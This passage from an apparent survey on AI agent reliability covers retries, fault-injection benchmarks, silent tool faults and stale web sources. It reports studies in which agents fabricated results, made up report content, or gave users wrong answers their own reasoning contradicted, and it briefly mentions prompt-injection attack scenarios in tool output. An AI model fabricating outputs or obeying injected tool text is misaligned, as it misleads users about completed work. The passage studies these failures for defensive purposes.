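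*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by what the agent should do next. The agent should repeat the call after a transient error and correct the call after a fixable one, such as an empty field. After an unrecoverable error, such as a missing permission, it should stop and tell the user. The paper classes a fourth group, which includes missing files, as ambiguous because the right action depends on the situation.

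### How much retries can help

Suppose a task needs 12 calls and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. If the agent never retries, the run succeeds only if all 12 calls work the first time, which has a probability of $0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$. If the agent can make up to three attempts per call, a call fails only when all three attempts fail, which happens once in 1,000 calls. The chance that the run succeeds rises to $0.999^{12} \approx 98.8\%$. In general, with fault rate $f$, up to $k$ attempts per call and $n$ necessary calls, the probability is

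$$P = (1 - f^k)^n.$$

These retries add little work. The average call takes 1.11 attempts, so the agent sends about 13 requests instead of 12.

Longer tasks need more attempts per call. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on tasks such as filling the gaps in a course timetable without exceeding limits on cost and difficulty. The benchmark randomly rejected 10% or 30% of the agent's tool calls to imitate network and service errors. The agent did noticeably worse at 10% and worse still at 30%, especially on timetables with many gaps and many misleading options. The paper shows these results only as a heatmap, without an average for each fault rate.

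Without faults, the model took an average of 156 steps per task across the benchmark. If the first rejected call had ended each run, almost no run of that length would have succeeded even at the 10% fault rate, so the model must have recovered from many rejections. If all 156 steps were necessary calls and the harness automatically retried rejected ones, with up to three attempts per call, 86% of runs would complete every call at the 10% fault rate but only about 1% would at the 30% rate. Allowing eight attempts per call would raise the figure for the 30% rate to 99%.

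### When retries don't help

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. During an outage, it usually isn't. Let $c$ be the chance that an attempt fails when the previous attempt at the same call has just failed. The probability that the run succeeds is then

$$P = (1 - f c^{k-1})^n.$$

The table shows the result for the same 12 calls, with a 10% chance that the first attempt fails and up to three attempts per call.

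| Chance that a retry also fails | Example | Run succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Unrelated network errors | 98.8% |
| 50% | A brief overload | 74% |
| 90% | An outage that outlasts most retries | 36% |
| 100% | A permanent fault | 28% |

Retrying does not help when the fault is permanent. The calculation also still treats the 12 calls as independent. In a real outage, many calls fail together, so some runs fail repeatedly while others have no trouble.

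Retries are more likely to outlast an outage if the client waits between them. A common method is exponential backoff, where the client doubles the wait each time, for example from one second to two and then four. If a service is down for two minutes and each failed request returns at once, three attempts within the first five seconds will all fail. With exponential backoff starting at one second, the seventh retry comes after 127 seconds, when the service is working again. A client that waited one second each time would need about 120 retries to reach the end of the outage.

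Retries can make a rate-limit problem worse. Suppose a service accepts 100 requests a minute from a company whose agents need to send 120. It rejects 20, and if the agents immediately repeat each of those twice, the service receives 160 requests and still accepts only 100. Retries do more harm if the service counts rejected requests towards the limit or blocks clients that keep exceeding it. Waiting helps if the extra demand is temporary. Otherwise, the company has to send fewer requests, for example by fetching several records at once or reusing earlier results. When many agents share a limit, they should also randomize their waits so that they don't all retry at once.

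### Adding errors to existing web benchmarks

Kara and colleagues built WAREX to add errors to existing benchmarks and measure their effect on the same tasks. WAREX is a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent's browser and the website. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the tester installs a certificate that makes the browser trust the proxy. The proxy can then decrypt the website's replies, delay them or replace them with errors, and send them on. The tester doesn't have to change the agent's or the benchmark's code.

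Kara and colleagues used three kinds of fault. To simulate a network error, the proxy waited 10 seconds and then showed an error page. For a server error, it returned code 500. For a partly loaded page, it delayed the page's scripts by 10 seconds, which left some images missing and some buttons broken. In each case, they expected the agent to reload the page, as a person would.

A 2025 study tested GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks, all 112 REAL tasks and all 643 WebVoyager tasks, with a different harness for each benchmark. In some runs, the model was told to refresh the page after a temporary error instead of going to Google.

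| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, network errors and server errors each cut the average run from 12.6 steps to about three, because the agent usually gave up early. Telling the agent to refresh reversed about two fifths of the drop in success caused by network errors and half of the drop caused by server errors.

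On REAL, the instruction made little difference to success. With network errors, the agent completed five tasks without the instruction and four with it, even though the average run grew from 6.3 to 19.0 steps. With server errors, it completed about two more tasks with the instruction, which could easily be chance.

WebVoyager's harness sends the browser to Google when a page fails, which probably explains why server errors did less damage there. The agent could search for the information from Google and carry on. This doesn't help when the network is down. Kara and colleagues suggest that the model then reports the task as impossible, but these runs averaged 24.4 steps, compared with 17.1 without faults, so many agents can't have given up quickly. The instruction to refresh restored almost all of the lost success for both errors. (The main text of the paper gives a gain of only 0.25% for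 server errors on WebVoyager, which doesn't match the 11 points in its results table.)

The effect of late scripts depended on the software that controlled the browser. Agents that used Playwright on WebArena and REAL did noticeably worse when the delay exceeded five seconds, while the WebVoyager agent, which used Selenium, got worse only after 30 seconds. A model that receives only text may miss signs that a page hasn't finished loading. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times and Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, but gpt-oss-20b, which couldn't see screenshots, did so only 15 times.

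GPT-4o is now an old model, and it completed few WebArena tasks even without faults. Newer agents may lose much less. The drops also differ across the three benchmarks, so no single one is a reliable estimate of the general effect of a server error.

### Tools that stay broken

WAREX mostly used errors that a reload might fix. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents mainly on permanent faults. To choose a realistic mix, they collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and used a language model to classify them. Of the failures they used, 91.3% were permanent and only 0.75% were transient. The mix may underrepresent transient faults, because people seldom file bug reports about errors that disappear when they try again. Iannillo and colleagues describe it as a stress test for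 this reason.

MCP-Injector is software that sits between the agent and its tools. It can return an error, delay a reply by 30 seconds, leave a call hanging or alter the tool's output. Its developers ran 25 tasks with two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in three harnesses. They ran each combination three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector but no faults, and with faults. This made 1,350 runs in total.

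A language model scored the results. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But about 93% of runs with faults still finished within the time and step limits, so a user would usually have received some kind of answer.

The low scores don't necessarily mean the agents recovered badly. Once a permanent fault occurred, the injector applied it to every later tool call in the run, so switching tools couldn't get around it. About a fifth of the faults in the mix changed the output without producing an error. In runs where every call returned an error, the best response was often to stop and explain the problem, but the judge gave little credit for this. In a Google Maps task, the agent said the search tool wasn't working and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. In a unit-conversion task, an agent answered from memory without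 calling any tools and scored 9.3 for task completion. That may be acceptable for converting miles to kilometres, but an agent can't get today's exchange rate that way.

The harness affected what the agents did after a failed call.

| Harness | Tried another tool | Repeated the same tool | Stopped calling tools and answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Bench | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
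| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

The MCP-Bench harness prompts the model for a new plan after each round, which probably encourages it to try other tools. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined from this harness, gpt-oss-120b often attributed failures to its tool-call arguments and tried small variations, but it never determined whether a fault was permanent. In one run, it called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

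Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so MCP-Injector's results provide very little evidence about how well agents handle errors that a retry would fix.

### How the agent learns about an error

An agent may fail to retry even when a retry would work. Woo and colleagues first tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on made-up conversations in which a tool call had just failed. When the error appeared only in the tool's reply, five of the six models repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

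The researchers then tested two changes to how the model received the error. One added a sentence of guidance, for example that the failure was temporary and the same call should work next time. The other moved the error from the tool's reply to a note in the user's message. Each change alone helped five of the six models choose the right action after transient and fixable errors. Moving the error improved the results of four models even when the guidance was the same, so placement also mattered.

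One version of the note replaced the failed call and its result in the conversation, which caused Llama-3.1-8B to keep calling tools after unrecoverable errors. Adding an order to stop calling tools made no difference in any of 60 cases, but placing a new user message after the failed call made the model stop in 59 of 60. Llama-3.3-70B had the same problem. It stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the original error, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed the call in a new user message.

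This last format also worked better than the original error message on failures inserted into records of real coding sessions, raising the share of correct next actions from about 21% to 56% for one model and from about 23% to 58% for another. Because the note tells the models what to do, these scores measure how well they follow advice about an error, not whether they can diagnose it themselves.

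To test the format on whole tasks, Woo and colleagues built software that recognises errors and adds the note automatically. The software raised success on explicit errors in the ToolMaze benchmark by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success rate on transient faults rose from 3% to 43%. The software made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

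The software had difficulty recognising errors. It gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9%, and no advice for the rest. A comparison system that was always given the correct fault type did 17 to 19 points better, even though it left its advice in the tool's reply. Clearer error labels from tools could therefore help more than moving the advice.

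The software also made a coding agent more likely to report that a service had refused access. In the test, the agent had to fetch data, write a result file and check it. With the added notes, it reported the access problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. Without them, it reported the problem in four of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. It also wrote result files without any data to put in them, in two runs with Qwen3-8B and three with Qwen3-32B.

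This method has two risks. A note that encourages the agent to repeat a payment could make it pay twice. Copying an error into the user's message could also give a malicious tool more influence, because models tend to treat user messages as more authoritative than tool output.

### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that a larger model doesn't tolerate faults better, but their experiment could have missed a large difference in either direction. They measured what share of its normal score each model kept when faults occurred. The estimated difference between the 120B and 20B models was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 39 percentage points in favour of the smaller model to 37 in favour of the larger one.

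The comparison was also unlikely to show what a more capable model can do. Without faults, the two models scored almost the same on completed runs (8.37 for the larger and 8.13 for the smaller). With a permanent fault affecting every call, choosing the next tool more carefully would have made little difference.

With faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. About half of this gap also appeared without faults, and the rest could be due to chance. Nearly all the unfinished runs hit the time limit, and the larger model wrote longer outputs, so it may have run out of time for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

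Other results are mixed on whether larger models handle faults better. In Woo and colleagues' coding test, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks with a transient fault when it had the added notes, whereas Qwen3-8B passed two. But when the service refused access and there were no notes, the larger model was slightly more likely to make up a result. In the earlier test of six models, only Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest, reliably repeated calls after transient errors. AgentCE-Bench doesn't provide a comparison because Yang and colleagues tested only one model with faults.

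Size alone doesn't guarantee good recovery, but better models may still help. None of these comparisons includes a current frontier model. A better model might also plan a shorter route and meet fewer faults. If 10% of calls fail and there are no retries, a run with eight calls succeeds 43% of the time, compared with 28% for a run with 12. In MCP-Injector, however, the larger model met slightly more faults per run than the smaller one (4.6 compared with 3.9).

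### Fixing the model, the prompt or the harness

Developers could train a model to recognise errors and choose a response, which could in principle help with unfamiliar errors that fixed rules would miss. None of the studies above tested such training, but Woo and colleagues' results suggest that some models can already respond correctly when they receive the error in a different form.

Changing the prompt is easier, but its effect is hard to predict. In WAREX, the same instruction reversed nearly all of the drop in success rate on WebVoyager but almost none of it on REAL. Models also followed the instruction inconsistently. On REAL, Qwen2.5-VL reloaded the page 90 times after server errors but only twice after network errors, although the instruction covered both.

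The harness is a better place for routine retries because it can repeat a request on a fixed schedule without calling the model. This saves tokens and keeps repeated error messages out of the conversation. The harness can also respond differently to each type of error. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that retries timeouts with backoff, repairs invalid arguments, and replaces unavailable tools with equivalent ones. It then checks the result, and stops or asks for help when it reaches a limit on time, cost or attempts.

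They tested this system on 100 simulated tasks against two simpler methods. One always retried the failed step, and the other discarded the failed attempt and made a new plan.

| Method | 1 recovery attempt allowed | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always retry | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Always make a new plan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Choose by type of error | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

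Choosing a recovery method by type of error helped most when the system had only one chance to recover. With five chances, simple retries did almost as well. This may be because the simulation determined again on each recovery attempt whether a fault would occur, so even an "unavailable" tool could work the next time. With permanent faults, simple retries would do much worse.

The main simulation didn't use a live language model. In a smaller test that did, all three methods completed all 30 runs, so it can't show which is best. The differences between harnesses in MCP-Injector are also weak evidence. LangChain's scores fell least, but its agents made fewer tool calls than those in the MCP-Bench harness and sometimes scored well by answering without using the tools properly.

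A reasonable approach is to let the harness retry read-only requests after transient errors. If the retries fail, it should give the model the type of error, the number of attempts and a list of other available tools. The model can then look for another route or explain the problem to the user. Woo and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which the software that runs the tool labels the error and other software presents it to the model, but they haven't tested it.

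Developers also need to check that different parts of the system aren't all retrying the same call. If the network library, the harness and the model each make up to three attempts, one failing call can produce 27 requests. On a service that has just returned a 429 error, the extra requests could use up the rate limit for every other agent on the account.

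## Tool responses that are wrong but look normal

A silent fault is a response that is stale, incomplete or wrong but carries no error message, so it doesn't trigger a retry the way a timeout or server error does. In the flight example, the agent could avoid overspending only by doubting a plausible but outdated fare.

Developers also have trouble finding silent faults afterwards. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) explains that a tool failure leaves an error status in the log, but a corrupted response shows up only when someone compares the run with a clean one.

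### Common kinds of silent fault

- A stale value used to be correct. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, gave agents India's population from the 2011 census (1.21 billion) when the user had asked for the most recent figure (about 1.43 billion).
- A truncated list stops early. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, describe an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as the full set.
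- A missing page leaves a gap in the results. Some services start each page after the last date on the previous one. If two orders have the same date and the page ends between them, the second order never appears.
- A wrong unit or scale changes what a correct number means, for example when an agent reads pounds as kilograms. In Singh and colleagues' audit, an agent treated a score from the genetics database ChIP-Atlas as a general measure of confidence. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 100 is 100,000 times as significant as a score of 50, not twice.
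- An empty result can mean that the query failed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for people with the seniority `vice_president` and got no results. The same search with `vp`, the term the database uses, found 28,417.
- An ignored filter returns too much. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, misnamed a filter in a query to the chemistry database ChEMBL, which reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

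Dip and colleagues sent plausible mistakes like this one to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of the APIs failed silently at least once. This result doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

The way an API declares its rules affects whether a bad request produces an error. Li and colleagues sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When the tool description stated the allowed values in a form that software could check, all 111 bad requests produced an error. When only the prose stated them, 44 of 61 failed silently. All requests first went through software that checks them against the tool description, so the perfect result partly reflects that software's checks. The software belongs to Monid, which employs several of the researchers.

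Twelve models then used some of these services for ordinary tasks. They detected 12% of the resulting silent failures and repaired none. In 41% of cases, they told the user that something didn't exist when it did.

### AgentCheck: one altered response

AgentCheck measures the effect of a single bad tool response. It runs an agent normally and records every tool response, then repeats the task, replaying the recorded responses but altering one. If the agent starts making different calls, those go to the real tools. A developer can then add a possible fix and rerun the agent with the same fault.

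Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four types are tool failures: a timeout, a server error, a denied permission and a renamed field. Another four are silent data faults: a stale value, two tools that contradict each other, an answer to a different question, and an empty result with no error. The last four are attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's output. To pass a scenario with a silent fault, the agent has to flag the problem instead of relying on the response.

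They tested five agents, two of which used the same model in different harnesses and had the same scores in every group.

| Agent | Tool failures (of 40) | Silent data faults (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (each harness) | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

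Every agent did worst on silent data faults. In the India scenario, the tool's response included the year 2011, but three of the five agents still presented the census figure as current.

Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. With automatic retries, it passed 10 out of 10 scenarios each for timeouts (up from 3), server errors (up from 5) and refused permissions (up from 3). With stale data, it passed only 3 or 4 scenarios whichever fix they used. All the fixes combined raised its passes on empty results from 1 to 7.

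Retries succeeded partly because of the test design. AgentCheck alters only one response, so a second call gets a normal one, even after a permission refusal that would usually be permanent on a live service. A second call might also have corrected the stale values, but the software retries only after errors.

Ten scenarios per fault type is also a small sample. Without any fix, Llama passed 8 server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only 5 in the test of fixes, so a change of one or two passes is weak evidence. The researchers wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves and describe their findings as a hypothesis.

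### How often agents notice a wrong value

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they complete the task. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in areas such as travel booking and share trading. Some of the 1,920 runs had no fault. Kraishan set up each of the others to include a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value. To create a wrong value, Kraishan's software changed a number by 20–60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

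A language model labelled whether the agent had treated the response as a problem. Its input did not identify which responses were faulty. Its labels matched a person's on 86% of the runs both labelled.

Agents flagged 91.3% of explicit errors but only 58.8% of wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs where the relevant call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

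When a tool returned a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same final state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so the wrong values seem to have had little effect on the final state. But Kraishan compared the state of the simulated services, not what the agent told the user, so the comparison would miss an agent that read a wrong bank balance and reported it without changing the account.

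It isn't clear whether reasoning models are better at spotting silent faults. In Kraishan's study, they noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than related models without extended reasoning. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, which may have put models that reason privately at a disadvantage. However, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* that removing step-by-step reasoning increased the share of runs ending in a confident wrong answer by 8.3 percentage points.

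Evidence on prompting agents to check results is also mixed. Two Claude models noticed no more wrong values when Kraishan told them to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. But *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that telling agents to verify tool outputs made them use wrong ones less often. Most of its tasks were shorter than Kraishan's, which may have made the instruction easier to follow.

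Yang and colleagues also found that agents don't always act on their doubts. In one test, 14 models worked on arithmetic problems using a code tool that returned altered numbers. On problems they could solve without the tool, they gave the altered number 33.5% of the time. In some runs across the study, the model had the correct answer in its reasoning but gave the user the wrong one.

### An order based on last week's count

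Suppose an office-supply shop wants 200 boxes of paper in stock every Monday. Its agent asks an inventory tool for the current count, and the tool returns 40. That count was correct a week ago, but 160 boxes have since arrived and the shop has sold 15, so it now has 185.

The agent subtracts 40 from 200 and orders 160 boxes. It chooses the cheapest supplier, applies the right discount and enters the correct address. The supplier confirms the order, and the agent accurately reports what it bought. Every step after the first is correct, but the shop will have 345 boxes and room for only 250.

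| Check | Result in this example | When it would miss a stale count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamp | Catches the fault, because the count is a week old | The response has no date, or shows when the tool replied instead of when the count was made |
| Second source | Catches the fault, because the delivery and sales records imply 185 boxes | Both sources use the same old data |
| Range test | Misses the fault, because 40 is between 0 and 250 | The old count is still a possible one |
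| Read-back | Misses the fault, because the saved order matches what the agent sent | Always, because it checks the order and not the count behind it |

Reading a record back after changing it can reveal that a tool reported success without saving the change. A range test would catch a count of −5, or 4,000 boxes in a room that holds 250.

Requesting the count again would probably return 40 from the same cache. In *RITE* (2026), a test of silent errors in online shopping, adding a checker made agents notice errors and request data again more often, but only slightly improved their final success. Repeated requests that return the same wrong data may be one reason the improvement was small.

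*SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal a fault in time, too late or never. An agent can notice the mistake before ordering if the supplier's order form lists last week's delivery, but not if the first clue is a full storeroom. A test that records only the wrong order would give the agent the same score in both cases, although it overlooked a clue only in the first.

### What to do when a check fails

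A harness can run checks automatically, but it also has to do something with the result. Dip and colleagues tested this with faulty counts. Suppose a shop's API counts 60 red shoes in size 8, 440 red shoes in other sizes and 500 red shoes overall. For any working API,

$$N(\text{red, size 8}) + N(\text{red, other sizes}) = N(\text{red}).$$

An API that ignores the size filter returns a count of 500 for all three queries, which fails the check because two of the counts should add up to the third. The harness itself sends the two extra queries for each filter condition and repeats the check if it fails. The table shows average results for seven open models.

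| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a faulty API | Correct answers with a working API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn the model and allow it to say the count can't be determined | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count and reject unchecked answers | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone made little difference. When the harness withheld the count, the agents avoided wrong answers mostly by not answering. With a faulty API, they said in 95.8% of runs that they couldn't determine the count, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Declining to answer is useful before a purchase but frustrating for a user who needs a number.

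Dip and colleagues also tested three GPT-5.6 models. Without a check, the most error-prone, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs with a faulty API. Asking the three models to run the check themselves reduced their average error rate to 4.5%. But their share of correct answers with a working API fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they mostly refused to answer.

The equation would not have helped the paper shop, because last week's data is internally consistent. Other systems learn rules from normal responses, such as that prices are never negative. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used such rules to warn agents and suggest other tools, which raised task completion on the ToolMaze benchmark from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain disappeared when they removed the suggested tools. In Dip and colleagues' tests, the wrong counts looked ordinary, so such rules flagged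 only 3.5% of the runs that contained them, compared with 6.2% of normal runs.

### When a check is worth its cost

An agent can't verify everything, since the second source may need checking too. Let $p$ be the chance that a response is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong responses that a check catches, and $L$ the loss from acting on one. The check costs $c$ each time, raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of correct responses, and each false alarm costs $W$. The check is worth running if

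$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,W.$$

Suppose 1% of the paper shop's counts are wrong, a comparison with delivery records catches 90% of them, and each order based on a wrong count costs $500 in storage and returns. The comparison costs 5 cents, and 2% of correct counts cause a false alarm that takes $5 of an employee's time. On average, checking saves $4.50 per order and costs about 15 cents, so the agent should check before every order. If a colleague only wants to know roughly how much paper is left and a wrong answer would cost $1, checking saves less than a cent on average and isn't worth it.

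Relying on the agent to flag wrong responses itself would produce many more false alarms. If 1% of responses were wrong and an agent flagged correct and wrong values at the rates Kraishan measured, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and employees would soon learn to ignore them.

Some checks add almost no overhead. A harness can compare a timestamp with the current date without making another call, or reject a request whose parameters aren't in the API's published list. In Dip and colleagues' tests on nine real APIs, the agents received documentation with one misnamed filter. Rejecting unlisted parameters reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%, about as much as the team's full system did. API providers can also prevent some silent faults. When Li and colleagues added the allowed terms to a tool description in machine-readable form, failures caused by unrecognised terms fell from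 all 88 attempts to none of 89.

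## Outdated, contradictory and poor web content

A research agent searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer that cites them. Like a tool's response, a web page can contain wrong information without showing an error message. But a research agent usually has many pages to choose from, so its answer depends on which ones it finds, opens and relies on.

### From a question to a cited answer

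An agent can go wrong before it reads anything, by not searching for a fact that may have changed. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to plan five days in Normandy. The model recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027, without checking whether it was open. When asked about the museum directly, the same model found the closure and suggested alternatives.

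If the agent does search, it gets a list of pages ranked mostly by how well they match the query, and people who want visitors write pages to match. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) describes a test that added machine-written pages of this kind to a document collection. When these pages made up half of the collection, they filled more than 68% of the results from a standard keyword search and 76% of the results ranked by a language model. The answers stayed about as accurate because the added pages were of good quality, but nearly all the evidence was machine-written. If such pages repeat one another's mistakes, the agent may find no independent page that contradicts them.

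An agent typically chooses which search results to open based on each one's title, site name and short snippet. The snippet can leave out the date or the sentence that says an offer has ended. Some sites block the agent, and behind a paywall it may see only the first paragraph of an article. The agent may then rely on another site's summary of the article, including any errors in it. Many pages also have no date, so the agent can't easily tell how old they are.

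When several sites copy the same error, an agent may mistake the copies for agreement. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called DeepHalluBench, agents favoured evidence they came across early or repeatedly.

Citations don't guarantee that an agent used its sources correctly. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) examined about 1,000 reports by research agents. More than 32% of the failures involved finding, combining or checking evidence, and more than 39% arose in writing the report, often because the agent made up professional-sounding content. The highest citation accuracy was 66%.

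### Old copies and missing text

An agent that picks the right page may still receive an old copy. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google sell to developers in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. They set up two websites, hid unique codes in the pages, and asked each service questions that it could answer only by reading those codes. They then compared the answers with the websites' logs to tell whether a service had fetched the page again or reused a stored copy.

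After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's service kept using the old copy for about 30 minutes. It then fetched the new version, but about 60% of its later answers were still outdated. Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more. The researchers also asked the services for public numbers that only go up, such as the length of a blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about one hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven.

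How much an eleven-hour delay matters depends on the page. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates how quickly the pages behind different kinds of question change. If half of a group of pages change within time $h$, and they change at a steady rate, the chance that a copy of age $a$ differs from the current page is

$$P = 1 - 2^{-a/h}.$$

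The estimated half-life is 3 hours for pages behind fast-changing questions, 15 hours for the medium group and 16 days for the slow group. An eleven-hour-old copy would differ from the live page in 92%, 40% and 2% of cases respectively. But a page can change without affecting the answer, as the pages behind "timeless" questions show with their half-life of 22 days.

The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also failed to read text that a page adds through JavaScript, which many sites use to load their main content. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a long page and gave the user no notice that it had skipped the rest.

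When a page failed once and the researchers then repaired it, Anthropic's service also kept reporting it as broken throughout the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. These problems arise in the search service, so a better model using it would probably receive the same outdated or incomplete page. The audit doesn't show how many ordinary answers are wrong as a result.

### What a good answer does with a bad source

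Web content can mislead an agent in three main ways, and each calls for a different response.

- **The source is outdated.** It was right when someone wrote it, like a guidebook page from before the museum closed. A good answer gives the current fact, with a date if the fact is likely to change again.
- **The sources disagree.** Two sites may give different populations for a city because one includes the suburbs. A good answer explains the difference, or reports both figures if it can't find the reason.
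- **The source was never reliable.** It may cite a study that doesn't exist. A good answer doesn't use the claim, however professional the page looks, and mentions it only if the user is likely to come across it.

Choosing the newest page can help with outdated sources, but a page with an invented study may be the newest of all.

### Agents that don't look for changes

Phukan and colleagues measured how often agents overlook recent changes. They collected deaths and departures from office after each model's training data ended, and wrote a direct and an indirect question about each. The direct question might ask whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect one might ask for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book, and the agent fails if it recommends Hoare.

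The eight models tested included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. With high reasoning effort, the models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly all configurations. When they used their own search tools, their accuracy was lower on the indirect questions than on the direct ones, by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. The gap was smaller for departures from office (15.0 and 18.7 points), perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change.

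Most failures on questions about deaths happened because the agent never searched to check whether the person was still alive. At low effort, GPT-5.4 ran no searches for 58.5% of the indirect ones. At high effort, it searched for 97.5% of them and did better than every other model.

The benchmark kept an indirect question only if the model, without search, recommended the person every time. This makes it a good test of whether search corrects an outdated belief, but ordinary requests would produce outdated recommendations less often than its results suggest.

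### Search results that conflict or don't help

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions whose search results contain conflicting answers or no correct answer. The main set, Seal-0, has 111 questions that GPT-4.1 and several other models failed in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. Seal-Hard adds 143 somewhat easier questions. GPT-5 with search answered 43.2% of Seal-0 and 63.8% of Seal-Hard correctly, but GPT-5 came out after the questions were public, so it might have had access to some of the answers.

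Search results sometimes made a model less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of Seal-Hard questions correctly from memory but only 11.0% when the researchers put Google results in its prompt. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, so poor pages seem to have led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones. On questions whose answers change quickly, its accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%.

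SealQA's questions are also hard for people. Five graduate-level researchers with unlimited Google searches and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, compared with 28.0% for o3, the best model in that comparison. When given five pages per question, one with the right answer and four that were misleading or contradictory, the researchers averaged only 50.4%. A low score on SealQA therefore doesn't mean an agent is worse than a person at ordinary searches.

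Contradictions can also appear in documents the user supplies. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), three research agents attempted 70 management-consulting tasks, each with two to four input files. The files contained deliberate traps, such as tables with inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicted the main text. An agent might also have to calculate a weighted average where a simple average would give a plausible but wrong number.

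Former consultants rated each report on five criteria from 0 to 3. A report was acceptable if it averaged at least 2.5, had no zeros and passed at least 80% of a list of specific checks. OpenAI's o3-deep-research produced 11 acceptable reports (15.7%), and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced nine each (12.9%). These differences could easily be due to chance.

The tasks had no version without traps, so it's unclear how much the traps lowered the scores. Some reports failed for other reasons, such as Claude's trouble opening files. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It reports that Gemini received more zeros than the other two agents combined, but gives the counts as 74 for Gemini, 62 for Claude and 35 for o3.

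### One false page among many true ones

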